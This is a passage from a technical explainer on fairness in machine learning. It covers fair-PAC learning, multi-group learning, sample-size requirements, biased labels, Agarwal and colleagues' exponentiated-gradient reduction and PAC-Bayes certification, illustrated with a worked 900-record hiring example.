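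They replace the usual requirement with a stronger one. Every small deviation from equality, in either direction, must be achievable by some classifier in the class, both in the population and on the training data. For equal opportunity, this means the class must include rules that slightly favour A and rules that slightly favour B. Under this and other technical conditions, they bound the difference between the lowest expected loss that satisfies the constraints and the value the training procedure computes. The bound shrinks as the model class becomes richer and as the smallest sample grows. It is larger when the constraints have large Lagrange multipliers, because a small error in measuring fairness then has a large effect on the loss.

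This bound concerns the value of the training problem and doesn't guarantee that the classifier at which training stops satisfies the constraint. The method also needs smooth losses, so in their experiments Barthakur and Chamon replaced the yes-or-no decision with a steep curve during training. They trained models for demographic parity on ten random splits of the COMPAS reoffending data. Requiring exact equality gave the lowest disparity between groups, about the same as a tolerance of 0.0001, while a tolerance of 0.01 left noticeably more.

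### Minimising a single measure of harm

Cousins (2021), in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, avoids constraints altogether, partly because of problems like the one at the 20% limit. A learner may need an unlimited amount of data to tell whether a rule falls just inside a constraint or just outside it. Cousins instead combines the groups' losses into one number, called malfare, which the learner minimises. If group i has weight wᵢ and expected loss Rᵢ,

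malfare = (Σ wᵢ Rᵢᵖ)^(1/p), with p ≥ 1.

This formula follows from a set of axioms. The fairness axiom requires that malfare never rise when the groups' losses move closer to their average and the average stays the same. With p = 1, malfare is the ordinary average of the groups' losses, and as p grows it approaches the loss of the worst-off group.

In the 1,000-applicant example, h* has an error rate of 20% in both groups, so its malfare is 20% for every p. The rule that rejects all of group B has error rates of 20% and 50%. Its malfare is 27.5% for p = 1, 30.4% for p = 2 and close to 50% for very large p. But malfare depends only on the losses, so if every error counts equally, accepting everyone in group B has the same malfare as rejecting everyone, although the difference would matter a great deal to the qualified people in B.

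A class is fair-PAC learnable if some algorithm, with probability at least 1 − δ, finds a classifier whose malfare is within ε of the lowest in the class. The algorithm must work for every p, every set of weights and every distribution within each group. The amount of data it needs may depend only on ε, δ, the class and the number of groups.

In the realizable case, where some rule in the class makes no errors in any group, an ordinary PAC learner is enough. Suppose there are four groups and the employer wants an error rate of at most 0.04 in each:

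1. Build a training set in which each example is equally likely to come from any of the four groups.
2. Ask an ordinary PAC learner for an error of at most 0.01 on this mixture.
3. The error on the mixture is the average of the four groups' error rates, so those rates add up to at most 0.04. No single group's rate can then exceed 0.04.

Malfare is never higher than the worst group's loss, so it is also at most 0.04, whatever the value of p. With 1,000 candidate rules and δ = 0.05, the formula for the realizable case gives a sample size of 991, or about 248 examples from each group. An ordinary learner would need 248 examples to reach an error of 0.04 on a single group, so learning the four groups separately would take about the same total.

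The argument fails in the agnostic case, where the groups' errors can't all be zero. The ordinary learner is then guaranteed only to bring the average error close to the lowest possible average, and most of that error may fall on one group. Cousins gives an example with two possible outputs, a and b. Everyone in one group wants a, everyone in the other wants b, and the classifier cannot tell the groups apart. Giving a to everyone produces error rates of 0% and 100%, while giving each output to half the people in each group produces 50% and 50%. The average is 50% in both cases, so minimising it does not favour the even split.

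Changing the weights of the groups doesn't fix this. If one group has even slightly more weight, the learner gives everyone the output that group wants. If the weights are equal, all rules score the same. So no weighting reliably produces the even split, which is the best outcome for the worst-off group. Choosing at random between the two extreme rules for each person would achieve that split, but a single call to an ordinary learner doesn't return such a combination.

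Fair learning is still possible in the agnostic case. Cousins proves that, for binary classification, every PAC learnable class is also fair-PAC learnable by a learner that minimises malfare directly on the sample. With two groups, 1,000 rules and ε = δ = 0.05, this takes about 9,032 examples from each group, slightly more than the 8,478 that ordinary learning needs for a single population. Cousins's paper leaves open whether an efficient PAC learner always implies an efficient fair-PAC learner.

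*Realizable Learning is All You Need* (Hopkins, Kane and colleagues, 2023) gives another way to turn a realizable learner into an agnostic one. The method runs the realizable learner on an unlabeled sample, once for each labeling that some rule in the class could produce, then picks the best of the resulting classifiers on a second, labeled sample. By the mixture argument, if one of these classifiers disagrees with the best rule on at most 1% of an equal mixture of four groups, it disagrees on at most 4% of any one group, so picking the classifier with the lowest malfare works. However, the number of labelings can be enormous, and the paper notes that no general reduction of this kind can be efficient unless P = NP.

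### Competing with each group's best rule

A low malfare can still involve a sacrifice by one group for another. Multi-group learning doesn't allow this. For a collection of groups, which may overlap, the learner must return a classifier f such that, for every group g,

error of f in g ≤ (lowest error in g of any rule in H) + ε.

Multi-group learning doesn't require the groups' error rates to be equal. In the earlier example with unequal base rates, h* accepted 80% of the qualified people in A and 63% in B, but it was the best rule for each group separately. Multi-group learning would therefore allow h*, whereas requiring equal opportunity ruled it out and added 47 errors.

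If the groups overlap, their best rules can conflict. *Group-realizable multi-group learning by minimizing empirical risk* (Ardeshir, Deng and colleagues, 2026) describes a population of three equal parts. The first part belongs only to group 1, the second to both groups and the third only to group 2. The shares of positive labels are 1/2, 2/3 and 0. If the only available rules are "accept everyone" and "reject everyone", accepting everyone is best for group 1 and rejecting everyone is best for group 2.

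Combining rules does better. Accepting everyone in group 1 and rejecting everyone else gives group 1 an error rate of 5/12, the same as its best rule, and group 2 an error rate of 1/6, half that of its best rule. Algorithms for multi-group learning therefore usually combine several rules from the class instead of choosing one.

Ardeshir and colleagues' main result, from January 2026, concerns the group-realizable case, in which each group has some rule that makes no errors on it. They let ERM search a larger class, made up of all classifiers that agree with some rule in H on each group. This larger class can have infinite VC dimension, which would normally make ERM unreliable. It works here because the guarantee looks at only one group at a time, and within a group the larger class is no richer than H. If the smallest group makes up a share s of the population, the number of examples needed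 is roughly

[(d_H + d_G) ln(1/(sε)) + ln(1/δ)] / (sε),

where d_H is at most the VC dimension of H, and d_G is the VC dimension of the collection of groups. The excess error in a group falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of examples from that group. In the agnostic case it falls only as 1/√N, the same contrast as in ordinary PAC learning.

Finding the classifier that gives this improvement is NP-hard in general, although Ardeshir and colleagues describe an alternative that avoids the problem in some cases. The improvement also depends on group-realizability, a strong assumption that could hold for recognising handwritten digits, but not for hiring. In the three-part example, no rule is perfect for group 1, and the larger class contains only "accept everyone" and "reject everyone", so ERM can't find the combination that works.

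### The smallest group decides the sample size

A guarantee for each group requires enough examples from each group. A guarantee of equal opportunity requires enough qualified people from each group, because it compares only the rates at which qualified people are accepted. A large dataset can therefore still contain too few of the examples a guarantee needs.

Suppose a learner has 1,000 candidate rules and must estimate each rule's overall error and its rate for each of two groups. With 95% confidence, these estimates must all be within 2.5 percentage points of the true values simultaneously. The gap between the two groups' rates is then correct to within 5 points. The formula for finite classes requires 9,357 relevant examples for each quantity. The total number of records needed depends on how common those examples are.

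| Quantity | Share of records that are relevant | Records needed, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Overall error | all | 9,357 |
| Error rate in group B | 25% | 37,428 |
| Acceptance rate among B's qualified people | 12.5% | 74,856 |
| The same, if four in five of B's qualified people are missing | 2.8% | 336,852 |

These numbers are sufficient in the worst case, and a real problem may need far fewer. But the ratios between the rows apply to any method that estimates the rates from the sample. For a single fixed rule such as h*, the 95% margin of error is about 7 points with the 125 qualified people in group B, and about 16 points with the 25 recorded positives in the 900-record file. With unlimited data biased in the same way as that file, equal opportunity recovers h*, but the bias that makes the constraint useful also removes most of the examples needed to enforce it.

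An experiment by Cousins shows the problem on census data with five racial and ethnic groups. The task was to predict whether a person earned at least $50,000 a year. As p increased, training loss fell for most high-loss groups, first mainly for Black people (9.6% of the data) and later for Native Americans (1%). Performance on new data generally improved for these groups too, but in the smallest groups it improved much less than performance on the training data. Some groups had only about 400 members, and giving them more influence on the model made it easier to overfit to them.

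*Learning Non-Discriminatory Predictors*, an early paper in this area by Woodworth and colleagues, brought Hardt and colleagues' fairness criterion into learning theory in 2017. According to Rothblum and Yona, Woodworth and colleagues relaxed the criterion because learning under the original was computationally intractable.

Recent bounds are more precise, and they show that stricter guarantees can increase the number of examples needed by more than a constant factor. Multicalibration applies to classifiers that output a probability. Among the members of a group who are given a 70% chance of a positive label, about 70% should have one, and the same must hold for every predicted value in every group. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) shows that an average calibration error of ε requires about 1/ε³ examples, ignoring logarithmic factors, when the number of groups may grow as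 ε shrinks. With a fixed number of groups, about 1/ε² is enough. At ε = 0.05, these come to 8,000 and 400 examples, before constants.

That result weights each group's error by the group's size. To get an error of 0.05 within a group that makes up a quarter of the population, the learner must aim for 0.0125 overall. Under the 1/ε³ rate, that takes 64 times as much data as aiming for 0.05.

These calculations assume that the candidate rules were fixed in advance. In practice, a team may train a model, check its fairness gap, adjust the model and repeat this many times on the same data. The final gap can then look small simply because the team kept going until it found a model that suited this sample. *Information-Theoretic Generalization for Adaptive Learning Under Privacy and Fairness Constraints* (Zamani, Sadeghi and Skoglund, 2026) measures this risk by how much information the final model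 contains about the training data.

Limiting what a model reveals about the training data's sensitive attributes, such as race, is a form of fairness constraint, but it doesn't ensure that a demographic parity gap measured on the training data will be similar in the population. Ensuring that requires a limit on what the model reveals about the sensitive attributes and the other features together. Each further look at the data can use up more of this limit, so a team that wants a reliable measurement should set aside some data that it doesn't use for any adjustment.

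### Disparity without biased data

The No-Free-Fairness theorem, which Than published in June 2026, concerns disparity on clean data. Its bound on the ratio of error rates shows little by itself, but the proof shows how a large disparity can arise. It uses two groups and a learner with n training examples:

1. In the easy group, every label is 0.
2. The hard group consists of at least 2n equally likely types of people. A coin toss decides the label of each type, and everyone of the same type has the same label.
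3. The n examples cover at most n types, so the learner has no information about at least half of the hard group.
4. On those types, any guess is wrong half the time, so the expected error in the hard group is at least 25%.

A sensible learner soon learns that everyone in the easy group has the label 0 and makes no errors there. Its expected error rate is then at least 25% in the hard group and 0% in the easy group, even though all labels are correct and a perfect rule exists. The learner could equalize the error rates only by misclassifying people in the easy group on purpose. Than measures disparity by dividing the hard group's error rate by the easy group's, or by c if the easy group's rate is below c. If c is 0.01, the expected ratio in this example is at least 25.

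Besides allowing any labeling, the theorem assumes there are unlimited types of people. It also lets the population depend on the sample size, so a learner with more data would face a population with more types. If the class has finite VC dimension, this construction fails once the sample is large enough. The requirements in the table then apply, and more data from each group reduces the disparity.

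The proof doesn't rely on a shortage of examples from small groups, although Than attributes the result to one. The hard group can make up any share of the population, including 75% or 99%. It is hard because its labels follow no pattern.

Than's further conclusion, that strict relative fairness can require exponentially many examples, doesn't follow from the theorem. The argument uses a lower bound on the overall error that is proportional to c, but c is only part of how Than measures disparity and has no effect on the learner. The bound holds for every c up to 1, so in this setting the worst-case error stays above a quarter of the hard group's share of the population, however many examples the learner has. This happens because the labeling is unrestricted, whether or not there is a fairness requirement.

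### What happens when the labels are biased

Like the basic PAC guarantee, each of these definitions is about the distribution the data comes from, so none of them alone protects against biased labels.

Take the file in which 40% of group B's qualified people have negative labels. Among the people in B whom h* accepts, 60 have positive labels and 65 have negative ones. On these records, h* has an error rate of 32% in group B, and rejecting everyone in the group has an error rate of 30%. The true rates are 20% and 50%. With unlimited data of this kind, and a separate rule for each group, the definitions lead to these results:

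| Definition | Result for group B |
|---|---|
| PACF learning | Depends on the metric |
| Constrained PAC learning with equal opportunity | Follows h* |
| Constrained PAC learning with equalized odds | Follows h* if the class is rich enough, but adds errors in group A |
| Fair PAC learning | Rejects everyone, for every p |
| Multi-group learning | Rejects everyone, if ε is below 2 percentage points |
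| Multicalibration | Predicts a 48% chance for people whose true chance is 80% |

Fair PAC learning fails even when it considers only the worst-off group. Group B has the higher recorded error rate under both rules, so the learner chooses the rule that lowers B's rate from 32% to 30%, which rejects everyone in B. Multi-group learning fails for a similar reason. It guarantees group B a classifier almost as good as the best one for B, but it measures this with the biased labels.

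Equal opportunity works because, as Blum and Stangl explained, the recorded positives still represent group B's qualified people. Chamon and Ribeiro's definition doesn't ensure this. It requires the learner to enforce whichever constraint the employer chooses, so if the employer chose equalized odds, the learner would enforce it just as reliably, even though the biased data distort it.

PACF learning can also succeed, because its fairness condition doesn't use labels. Suppose again that the metric puts distance 0 between all the people whom h* accepts. If α and γ are small, the learner must treat nearly all of them alike. Together they have 360 positive labels and 140 negative ones, so it accepts them. But by choosing this metric, the employer assumes that people with equal features are equally qualified in both groups. That assumption is false for the second employer in the two-worlds example,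 and the resulting classifier makes more errors than one that rejects group B.

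## Training: turning the constraint into a weighted accuracy problem

On the 900-record file, the rule with the fewest errors among those that satisfy equal opportunity is h*. Finding that rule is a separate problem, because standard training software minimises errors and has no place to enter a fairness constraint. Most of it does accept a weight for each record, though. In *A Reductions Approach to Fair Classification*, Agarwal, Beygelzimer and colleagues (2018) show that this is enough. Their method is a reduction: it calls an ordinary learner over and over on the same records and changes the weights between calls until the constraint holds. (The mixture argument for fair-PAC learning needs only one call, but it works only for realizable problems.)

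### From a criterion to a price

The first step is to write the fairness criterion as a linear inequality between averages. For equal opportunity, one inequality is

(acceptance rate among all recorded positives) − (acceptance rate among B's recorded positives) ≤ ε,

where ε is the gap the employer tolerates. The left side is group B's shortfall. A second inequality with the signs reversed stops the learner from favouring B. With two groups this pair is enough, because if B's rate equals the overall rate, A's does too.

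Demographic parity, equalized odds and equal overall accuracy fit the same form. Calibration doesn't, because it groups people by the decision they received, and the method works only if the groups stay the same for every classifier the learner tries.

The second step is to allow randomised classifiers, which pick a rule from the class at random for each decision. A randomised classifier's error and acceptance rates are averages of its rules' rates, so the inequalities stay linear.

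The third step attaches a price μ ≥ 0, a Lagrange multiplier, to the shortfall:

L = error rate + μ × (shortfall − ε).

Each inequality has its own multiplier, which sets the penalty for violating it. If the multiplier is too small, the classifier that minimizes error plus penalty can still be unfair to B, and if it is too large, the learner gives up more accuracy than the constraint requires.

To find the right multipliers, Agarwal and colleagues set up a game. A learner picks classifiers to make L small, and an opponent picks multipliers, whose sum is at most M, to make L large. At an equilibrium, neither player can do better by changing its choice. If M is large enough, the learner's randomised classifier is then close to the most accurate one that satisfies the constraint.

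The opponent updates the prices by a method known as exponentiated gradient. Each inequality k has a running score θ_k that starts at zero. After every round, θ_k goes up by a fixed step size times the amount by which the latest classifier exceeded the limit, and goes down if the classifier was inside it. The multipliers are then

μ_k = M · exp(θ_k) / (1 + Σ exp(θ_j)).

The learner responds to each new set of penalties with its best single rule. The output is a random choice among all the rules so far, each equally likely. The game stops once neither side could change L in its favour by more than a chosen amount ω, such as 0.01.

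### The cost of each decision on each record

The learner can use ordinary software to compute its move. For a fixed Lagrange multiplier, L is a sum over records, so each record has a penalty for rejecting that person and a penalty for accepting them. The penalty for an error is 1, and the fairness term then adjusts the penalty for accepting a recorded positive.

In the 900-record file, B has 25 positives (25/900 of the records), and the two groups together have 400 (400/900). Accepting one of B's positives raises B's rate and, much less, the overall rate, so the adjustment is −(900/25)μ + (900/400)μ = −33.75μ. Accepting one of A's positives raises the overall rate but not B's, which widens B's shortfall, so the adjustment is +2.25μ.

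Agarwal and colleagues convert each pair of costs into a weight and a target label. The weight is the difference between the two costs, and the label is the decision with the lower cost.

| Records | Number | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting | Target label | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 375 | 1 | 2.25μ | positive | 1 − 2.25μ |
| B, positive | 25 | 1 | −33.75μ | positive | 1 + 33.75μ |
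| Either group, negative | 500 | 0 | 1 | negative | 1 |

The first row holds when μ is below 4/9. For any such μ, the positives have a total weight of 400, so the constraint only moves weight from A's positives to B's.

Ordinary ERM on the weighted records returns h* if two things are true. Among the members of B whom h* accepts, the 20 positives must outweigh the 25 negatives. This requires 20(1 + 33.75μ) > 25, so μ must exceed about 0.0074. Among the members of A whom h* accepts, the 300 positives must still outweigh the 75 negatives, so μ must be below 1/3. Any price in between works. (This is the range of λ given earlier for the cutoffs, in different units.)

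At μ = 4/45, or about 0.089, each of B's positives has weight 4 and each of A's has weight 0.8, a ratio of 5 to 1. An employer who knew that four in five of B's qualified people were missing would reweight by the same ratio, but here the employer doesn't need to know that.

### Two runs of the game

With a cap of 1, a step size of 0.1 and ε = 0, B's two multipliers are equal in the first round and cancel out, so the learner runs plain ERM and rejects everyone in B. It accepts 75% of all positives but none of B's, a shortfall of 0.75. B's net multiplier then rises to about 0.05, which gives B's positives a weight of 2.69 and A's a weight of 0.89. In the second round the learner returns h*, which has no shortfall, so the multipliers stop changing and every later round also returns h*.

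With ω = 0.01, the stopping rule ends the game after 72 rounds. The output classifier uses h* with probability 71/72 and the first round's rule with probability 1/72, so it accepts 78.9% of B's recorded positives and 80% of A's.

A badly chosen step size can make training fail. With a cap of 20 and the same step size, the constraint's multiplier soon swings between about −0.5 and 0.5, and the learner alternates between rejecting all of B and rejecting all of A. The average of these two classifiers accepts 40% of the positives in each group, so it looks perfectly fair, but it misclassifies 32% of the records, compared with 20% for h*. The problem is detectable because the game's measure of progress stays near 0.13 and never triggers the stopping rule.

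### The guarantee and its price

Agarwal and colleagues prove that, with a suitable step size, the game ends after at most

4ρ²M² ln(K + 1) / ω²

rounds, where K is the number of inequalities and ρ is the largest violation any rule can produce. The resulting classifier has an error within 2ω, plus a sampling error, of the best randomised classifier that satisfies the constraint. Its violation exceeds the allowed level by at most (1 + 2ω)/M, plus another sampling error.

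For most common hypothesis classes, the sampling error in accuracy shrinks as 1/√n, where n is the number of records. The sampling error in fairness again depends on the number of relevant records, here B's 25 positives. Ignoring constants, the error is 1/√900 ≈ 0.03 for accuracy and 1/√25 = 0.2 for fairness, so the fairness guarantee is six times looser.

The bound on the number of rounds is very loose. To limit the violation on the training records to about 5 percentage points, the employer needs a cap of about 20. With that cap and ω = 0.01, the theorem's bound is 15 million rounds, but the game on the 900 records takes about 4,500 with the step size the theorem prescribes. Every round is a full training run, which is fine for a simple scoring rule but takes a great deal of computation for a large neural network.

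The guarantee also compares the classifier with the best fair classifier on the distribution the records came from. If that distribution is biased, recovery still depends on the conditions for equal opportunity described earlier.

Agarwal and colleagues tested the method on four datasets, using a quarter of each for testing:

- 48,842 census records from the dataset known as Adult, where the task is to predict an income above $50,000
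- 7,918 defendants from COMPAS
- 20,649 law students, where the task is to predict who passes the bar exam
- 60,420 Dutch census records, where the task is to predict who has a prestigious job

They trained logistic regression and boosted decision trees under demographic parity and equalized odds, with tolerances from 0.001 to 0.1. Within statistical uncertainty, the reduction matched or beat all three rival methods. Hardt and colleagues' post-processing removed the disparity but sometimes made more errors. Kamiran and Calders' reweighting method was accurate but often left a large disparity, and their relabelling method often had lower accuracy and larger disparity than necessary. Most methods greatly reduced disparity with little loss of accuracy, and the relative loss was largest on the Dutch data.

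These tests show that the method can enforce a constraint efficiently. But they treated the recorded labels as correct, so they didn't test whether the method recovers the best rule for the population when the data misrepresent it.

### Does the learner still see the original data?

Under equal opportunity, for any penalty that yields h*, the learner trains on the original labels with new weights. Under demographic parity, by contrast, a penalty μ on the shortfall in B's acceptance rate gives the 900 records the following losses.

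| Records | Cost of rejecting | Cost of accepting |
|---|---|---|
| A, positive | 1 | μ |
| A, negative | 0 | 1 + μ |
| B, positive | 1 | −5μ |
| B, negative | 0 | 1 − 5μ |

Once μ exceeds 0.2, accepting one of B's negatives has a negative cost, so the conversion labels that record positive. At μ = 0.25, for example, all 150 members of B are labeled positive in the learner's copy of the file. The 125 recorded negatives each have weight 0.25, and the 25 recorded positives each have weight 2.25.

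In this example, the game converges to a penalty of 0.181, just below the point where labels flip, so the learner would train on flipped labels only in rounds where the penalty rises past that point. This is partly because the learner may use group membership. If it must use one rule for both groups, the penalty needed to satisfy parity can be higher, and the final rounds may then use flipped labels too.

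The stored file stays the same, so the data remain unchanged in the sense used so far, and anyone can reproduce each altered copy from the file and the weight on the constraint. An altered label means only that accepting the person now carries a smaller penalty than rejecting them. Software that takes the two penalties directly would return the same rule without changing any label. By contrast, Kamiran and Calders' relabelling method changes the labels of some people near the decision boundary and trains the final classifier on the result.

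An organisation that has told a regulator "we never trained on a changed label" may have made a false statement if it used this conversion with demographic parity. To avoid changing labels, it could pass the loss for each prediction directly to the learner. Under equal opportunity, it could instead keep the fairness penalty below 4/9, the point at which group A's positive examples would get negative target labels. A penalty of 4/9 or more is too high for training to return h* anyway.

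Kamiran and Calders' reweighting is a borderline case as well, since Agarwal and colleagues note that a suitable choice of multipliers reproduces its weights.

### Learners that don't minimise the weighted error

The guarantee assumes that every call to the learner returns the rule with the lowest weighted error, which is a strong requirement in theory. In practice, the method can be run with almost any learner. *BiMi Sheets* (2025), a collection of information sheets on bias mitigation methods, notes that the version in Fairlearn, an open-source Python library, only needs a learner that can fit a model and make predictions. The learner does not need to be given the constraint or anyone's group.

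Most such learners minimise a surrogate loss, a smooth approximation to the number of errors, because the true count jumps whenever a decision changes. If the surrogate leads to poor rules, the fairness penalty keeps rising while the fairness gap remains, or the gap closes only with far more errors than expected. A more flexible model or a different loss may help. The reduction still computes its penalties from actual decisions, so the gap remains visible even when the surrogate is a poor fit.

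Methods that replace the gap with a surrogate carry more risk. One common surrogate compares the groups' average scores. Suppose half of group A scores 1 point above the cutoff and half scores 1 point below, while a tenth of group B scores 9 points above and the rest score 1 point below. Both averages are at the cutoff, so the surrogate shows no gap, but the rule accepts 50% of A and 10% of B.

*Fair Supervised Learning Through Constraints on Smooth Nonconvex Unfairness-Measure Surrogates* (Khatti, Robinson and Curtis, 2025) recommends surrogates that stay between 0 and 1 and rise steeply at the cutoff. If every person's surrogate value is within γ of 0 or 1 and the surrogate gap is at most ε, the real gap in acceptance rates on the training data is at most ε + γ. In experiments that required a minimum ratio between the groups' acceptance rates, models trained with an ordinary S-shaped surrogate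 fell well short of that ratio, but models trained with one 50 times steeper came very close to it.

*Surrogate Losses for Fairness-Aware Classification* (Song, Yang and colleagues, 2026) studies when surrogates for both accuracy and fairness lead to the right classifier. Its conditions concern the slopes of the losses at the cutoff. Under demographic parity, one condition is that the slopes for the two labels in the accuracy loss differ by as much as the slopes for the two groups in the fairness loss. If the fairness loss is twice as steep as it should be, the effect is the same as doubling the weight on unfairness. When the conditions hold, a model that nearly minimises the surrogate objective also nearly achieves the best combination of real error and real unfairness.

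Song and colleagues also show that the multiplier on the fairness term must stay below a limit, or the training objective may have no minimum. For demographic parity on the 900 records, with the logistic loss for accuracy and a linear function for fairness, that limit is about 0.22 if the model can give each kind of applicant any score. Meeting the constraint takes a multiplier of 0.181, which leaves little room to set the multiplier too high. Above the limit, training can lower the objective without end by raising the scores of the people in B whom h* accepts. The reduction avoids this because its weights are never negative.

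Deep networks make the assumption even less realistic, since nobody can search all the networks of a given shape for the best one. In *FairALM*, Lokhande, Akash and colleagues (2020) replace the full search with one small gradient step per round, use a smooth surrogate, and keep only the final network. For a finite list of classifiers and an exact search, they prove that the gap in their version of the game shrinks roughly as 1/T after T rounds, faster than the 1/√T in Agarwal and colleagues' version. They describe the procedure for networks as an approximation.

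### Missing group labels

The reduction needs each person's group to compute the costs during training, but the finished classifier can be used without it. Many organisations don't have this information, in some cases because they choose not to ask for it. In the United States, lenders may not use race as an input to consumer lending models.

The usual workaround is to guess each person's group from other information, such as surname and address. *Multiaccurate Proxies for Downstream Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2022) explains that a good guess isn't necessarily a good substitute for the true group, because the estimated probabilities of membership must give the right group rates for every classifier the learner might consider. If each estimated rate is within α of the true one, a constraint based on the estimates matches the true constraint to within 2α.

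The true probability of group membership given a person's features is provably a perfect substitute for membership itself when equalising error rates, if group and label are independent among people with the same features. Biased records violate this condition because, among the people h* accepts, a much smaller share have a positive label in B than in A.

The damage can be severe, for example when the only feature is whether h* accepts a person. A person's probability of belonging to B is then 10.7% if h* accepts them (45 of 420) and 21.9% if h* rejects them (105 of 480). Weighting the recorded positives by these probabilities gives estimated acceptance rates of 82% for A and 66% for B, although the true rate is 80% for both. A learner that had to equalise the estimated rates would have to treat both kinds of applicant the same, and it would reject everyone.

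A proxy that gave every applicant the same probability of belonging to B would work perfectly here. It would give the correct 80% for both groups, even though it couldn't help identify who belongs to B. This fits Diana and colleagues' observation that a proxy can be suitable even when group membership is hard to predict.

A suitable proxy can be fitted on a separate dataset that includes group membership, with its probabilities chosen so that the rates computed from them are correct for every classifier in the class. An employer with biased records would need this dataset to contain the same kind of labels as the training file. If even a small sample with group labels is available, checking the proxy's rates on it is much safer than checking how often the proxy predicts group membership correctly.

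### When no good rule satisfies the constraint

The method can only find a fair classifier if some mixture of rules in the class is fair. Any class that contains the rule "reject everyone" meets this condition for demographic parity, equal opportunity and equalized odds. But that rule may be the only fair one available, in which case the learner returns a classifier that rejects almost everyone, which is easy to notice.

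If no mixture is fair enough, the multipliers rise to the cap and a gap remains. For example, the class might contain only two rules, both of which accept a smaller share of the qualified people in B than in A. The employer can add more flexible rules, let the classifier use group membership where the law permits it, or allow a larger gap.

Conflicting criteria can cause the same failure, because no algorithm can satisfy them all. Agarwal and colleagues note that their guarantee becomes vacuous in that case. The same limit applies to *A Generalised Exponentiated Gradient Approach to Enhance Fairness* (2026), which extends the method to several constraints at once and to tasks with more than two possible answers.

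### Random decisions and grid search

The game outputs a probability distribution over rules, and each decision uses a rule drawn at random from it, so two applicants with identical files can get different decisions. This may be unavoidable. Under demographic parity on the 900 records, the best rule has to accept 29% of the people in B whom h* rejects, and if nothing in their files distinguishes them, only a random draw can select the 29%. An employer might reasonably find that hard to defend to an applicant whom the draw rejected.

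Agarwal and colleagues also offer grid search, which trains one classifier at each of many fixed penalties for unfairness and keeps the one with the best balance of accuracy and fairness. In the example, this works well under equal opportunity, since any penalty between 0.0074 and 1/3 gives h* without randomization. It fails under demographic parity because penalties just below 0.181 give h*, which accepts 30% of B's recorded members and 50% of A's, while penalties just above 0.181 give a rule that accepts all of B.

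In Agarwal and colleagues' experiments, grid search sometimes missed the lowest disparities on the training data, but it performed almost as well as the full game on the test data. Grid search becomes impractical with more groups because it must search over more numbers. Going from two groups to four raises the count from one to three for demographic parity and from two to six for equalized odds.

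### An alternative without the game

*Fair Classification via Unconstrained Optimization* (Alabdulmohsin, 2020) trains the model once, without constraints, and then adjusts its decisions. The method relies on a theorem that the most accurate fair rule again uses a separate cutoff for each group, with random decisions only for people exactly at the cutoff. Finding the cutoffs is a small, smooth, unconstrained optimisation problem that stochastic gradient descent solves quickly.

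For demographic parity on the 900 records, this leads to the same solution as the game. The cutoffs on the recorded chance are 59% in A and 4.8% in B. The people in B whom h* rejects have a recorded chance exactly at B's cutoff, so a random draw accepts 29% of them.

The method is less convincing for equal opportunity. Alabdulmohsin includes this criterion by treating people with a positive label as a part of the population with its own adjustment. But an employer deciding on a new applicant doesn't know the label, so it can't tell which adjustment to apply. The experiments cover only parity in acceptance rates.

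The method also needs accurate estimates of each person's chance, since any error in them increases the bound on the final error. The bound also includes the term 8(2 + 1/γ)/N^(1/3), where N is the number of examples used for the adjustment and γ is the width of the zone of random decisions. With γ = 0.01, the value used in the experiments, this term alone exceeds 1 unless N is above roughly 540 million. The theorem therefore shows that the method works as N goes to infinity, but it guarantees little for a real dataset.

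On the Adult data, equalising men's and women's acceptance rates raised the test error only slightly, from 34.1% to 35.0%. But the error was already high before the constraint was applied. The neural networks of Khatti and colleagues misclassified only 15% to 19% of this dataset's training records under a single fairness limit. Alabdulmohsin also found that equalising the overall rates widened the gap between men and women among American Indians. Applying the constraint separately within each racial group fixed this with almost no further loss of accuracy.

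An employer who wants demographic parity and already has a well-calibrated model should probably try this method first, because it avoids repeated training. For equal opportunity, or when the classifier is not allowed to use group membership, the reduction is the better choice.

### How the reduction compares with newer methods

The strongest recent competitor does not train on the employer's data. It uses a tabular foundation model, a large pretrained network that reads a table of labeled examples and predicts the labels of new rows. In *Training Fair Tabular Foundation Models*, Kenfack, Cresswell and colleagues (2026) pretrained such a model, FairTFM, to make predictions that reveal little about whichever attribute the user marks as sensitive. They compared it with exponentiated gradient applied to logistic regression, random forests and XGBoost (a popular method based on decision trees).

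On income data from Alabama, FairTFM matched or beat the reduction on equal opportunity and equalized odds when the sensitive attribute was gender. When it was age, the reduction did better on both. FairTFM needed no retraining, while the reduction's models had to be retrained for each attribute, constraint and tolerance.

On 12 further tasks, the reduction lowered XGBoost's AUC from 0.803 to about 0.70, while one version of FairTFM scored 0.803 and was also fairer. AUC measures how well a model ranks people, with 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Part of the drop may occur because the reduction produces a mixture of yes-or-no rules, which ranks people coarsely. This matters much more to an employer who wants a ranked shortlist than to one who only needs decisions.

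*Where to Intervene?* (2026) tested fairness methods on synthetic data generated with added noise to protect privacy. Of the methods that act during training, only exponentiated gradient consistently improved fairness, though it helped less than methods that changed the data or adjusted the final decisions. Grid search had almost no effect, so its good results in 2018 may not carry over to noisier data.

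Measuring accuracy against recorded labels can also make a constraint that corrects for bias look worse than it is. On the 900 records, h* would score slightly below plain ERM, although h* is much better for the real applicants.

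## Certifying the result with PAC-Bayes bounds

The reduction returns a classifier that satisfies equal opportunity on the training records to within some tolerance. It may treat new applicants less equally, because training can meet that tolerance by fitting chance patterns in the sample. Laakom, Chen and colleagues note in *Fairness Overfitting in Machine Learning* (2025) that researchers have studied this problem far less than overfitting in accuracy, and that most fairness methods offer no guarantee against it.

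A uniform convergence guarantee has to cover every rule in the class, including rules the learner would never choose. A PAC-Bayes bound instead depends on what the learner actually chose. The employer can compute the bound from the training data after training and certify, with 95% confidence, that the true gap is no larger than the bound.

### A prior, a posterior and the distance between them

The method uses two probability distributions over the classifiers in the class. The employer fixes the first, the prior (π), before seeing any data, and could, for example, give extra weight to simple scoring rules. The learner chooses the second, the posterior (Q), after seeing the data, and it can be any distribution. Each decision then uses a classifier drawn at random from Q, much as with the random mixtures that the reduction returns.

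The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far the posterior has moved from the prior:

KL(Q‖π) = Σ Q(h) ln(Q(h)/π(h)).

The KL divergence is zero if the posterior and prior are the same. Suppose the prior gives equal weight to 1,000 rules. A posterior that puts all its weight on one rule has a KL of ln 1,000, or about 6.9, and one spread evenly over seven rules has a KL of about 5. For an infinite class, an integral replaces the sum in the KL formula, so the calculation doesn't require a finite number of rules.

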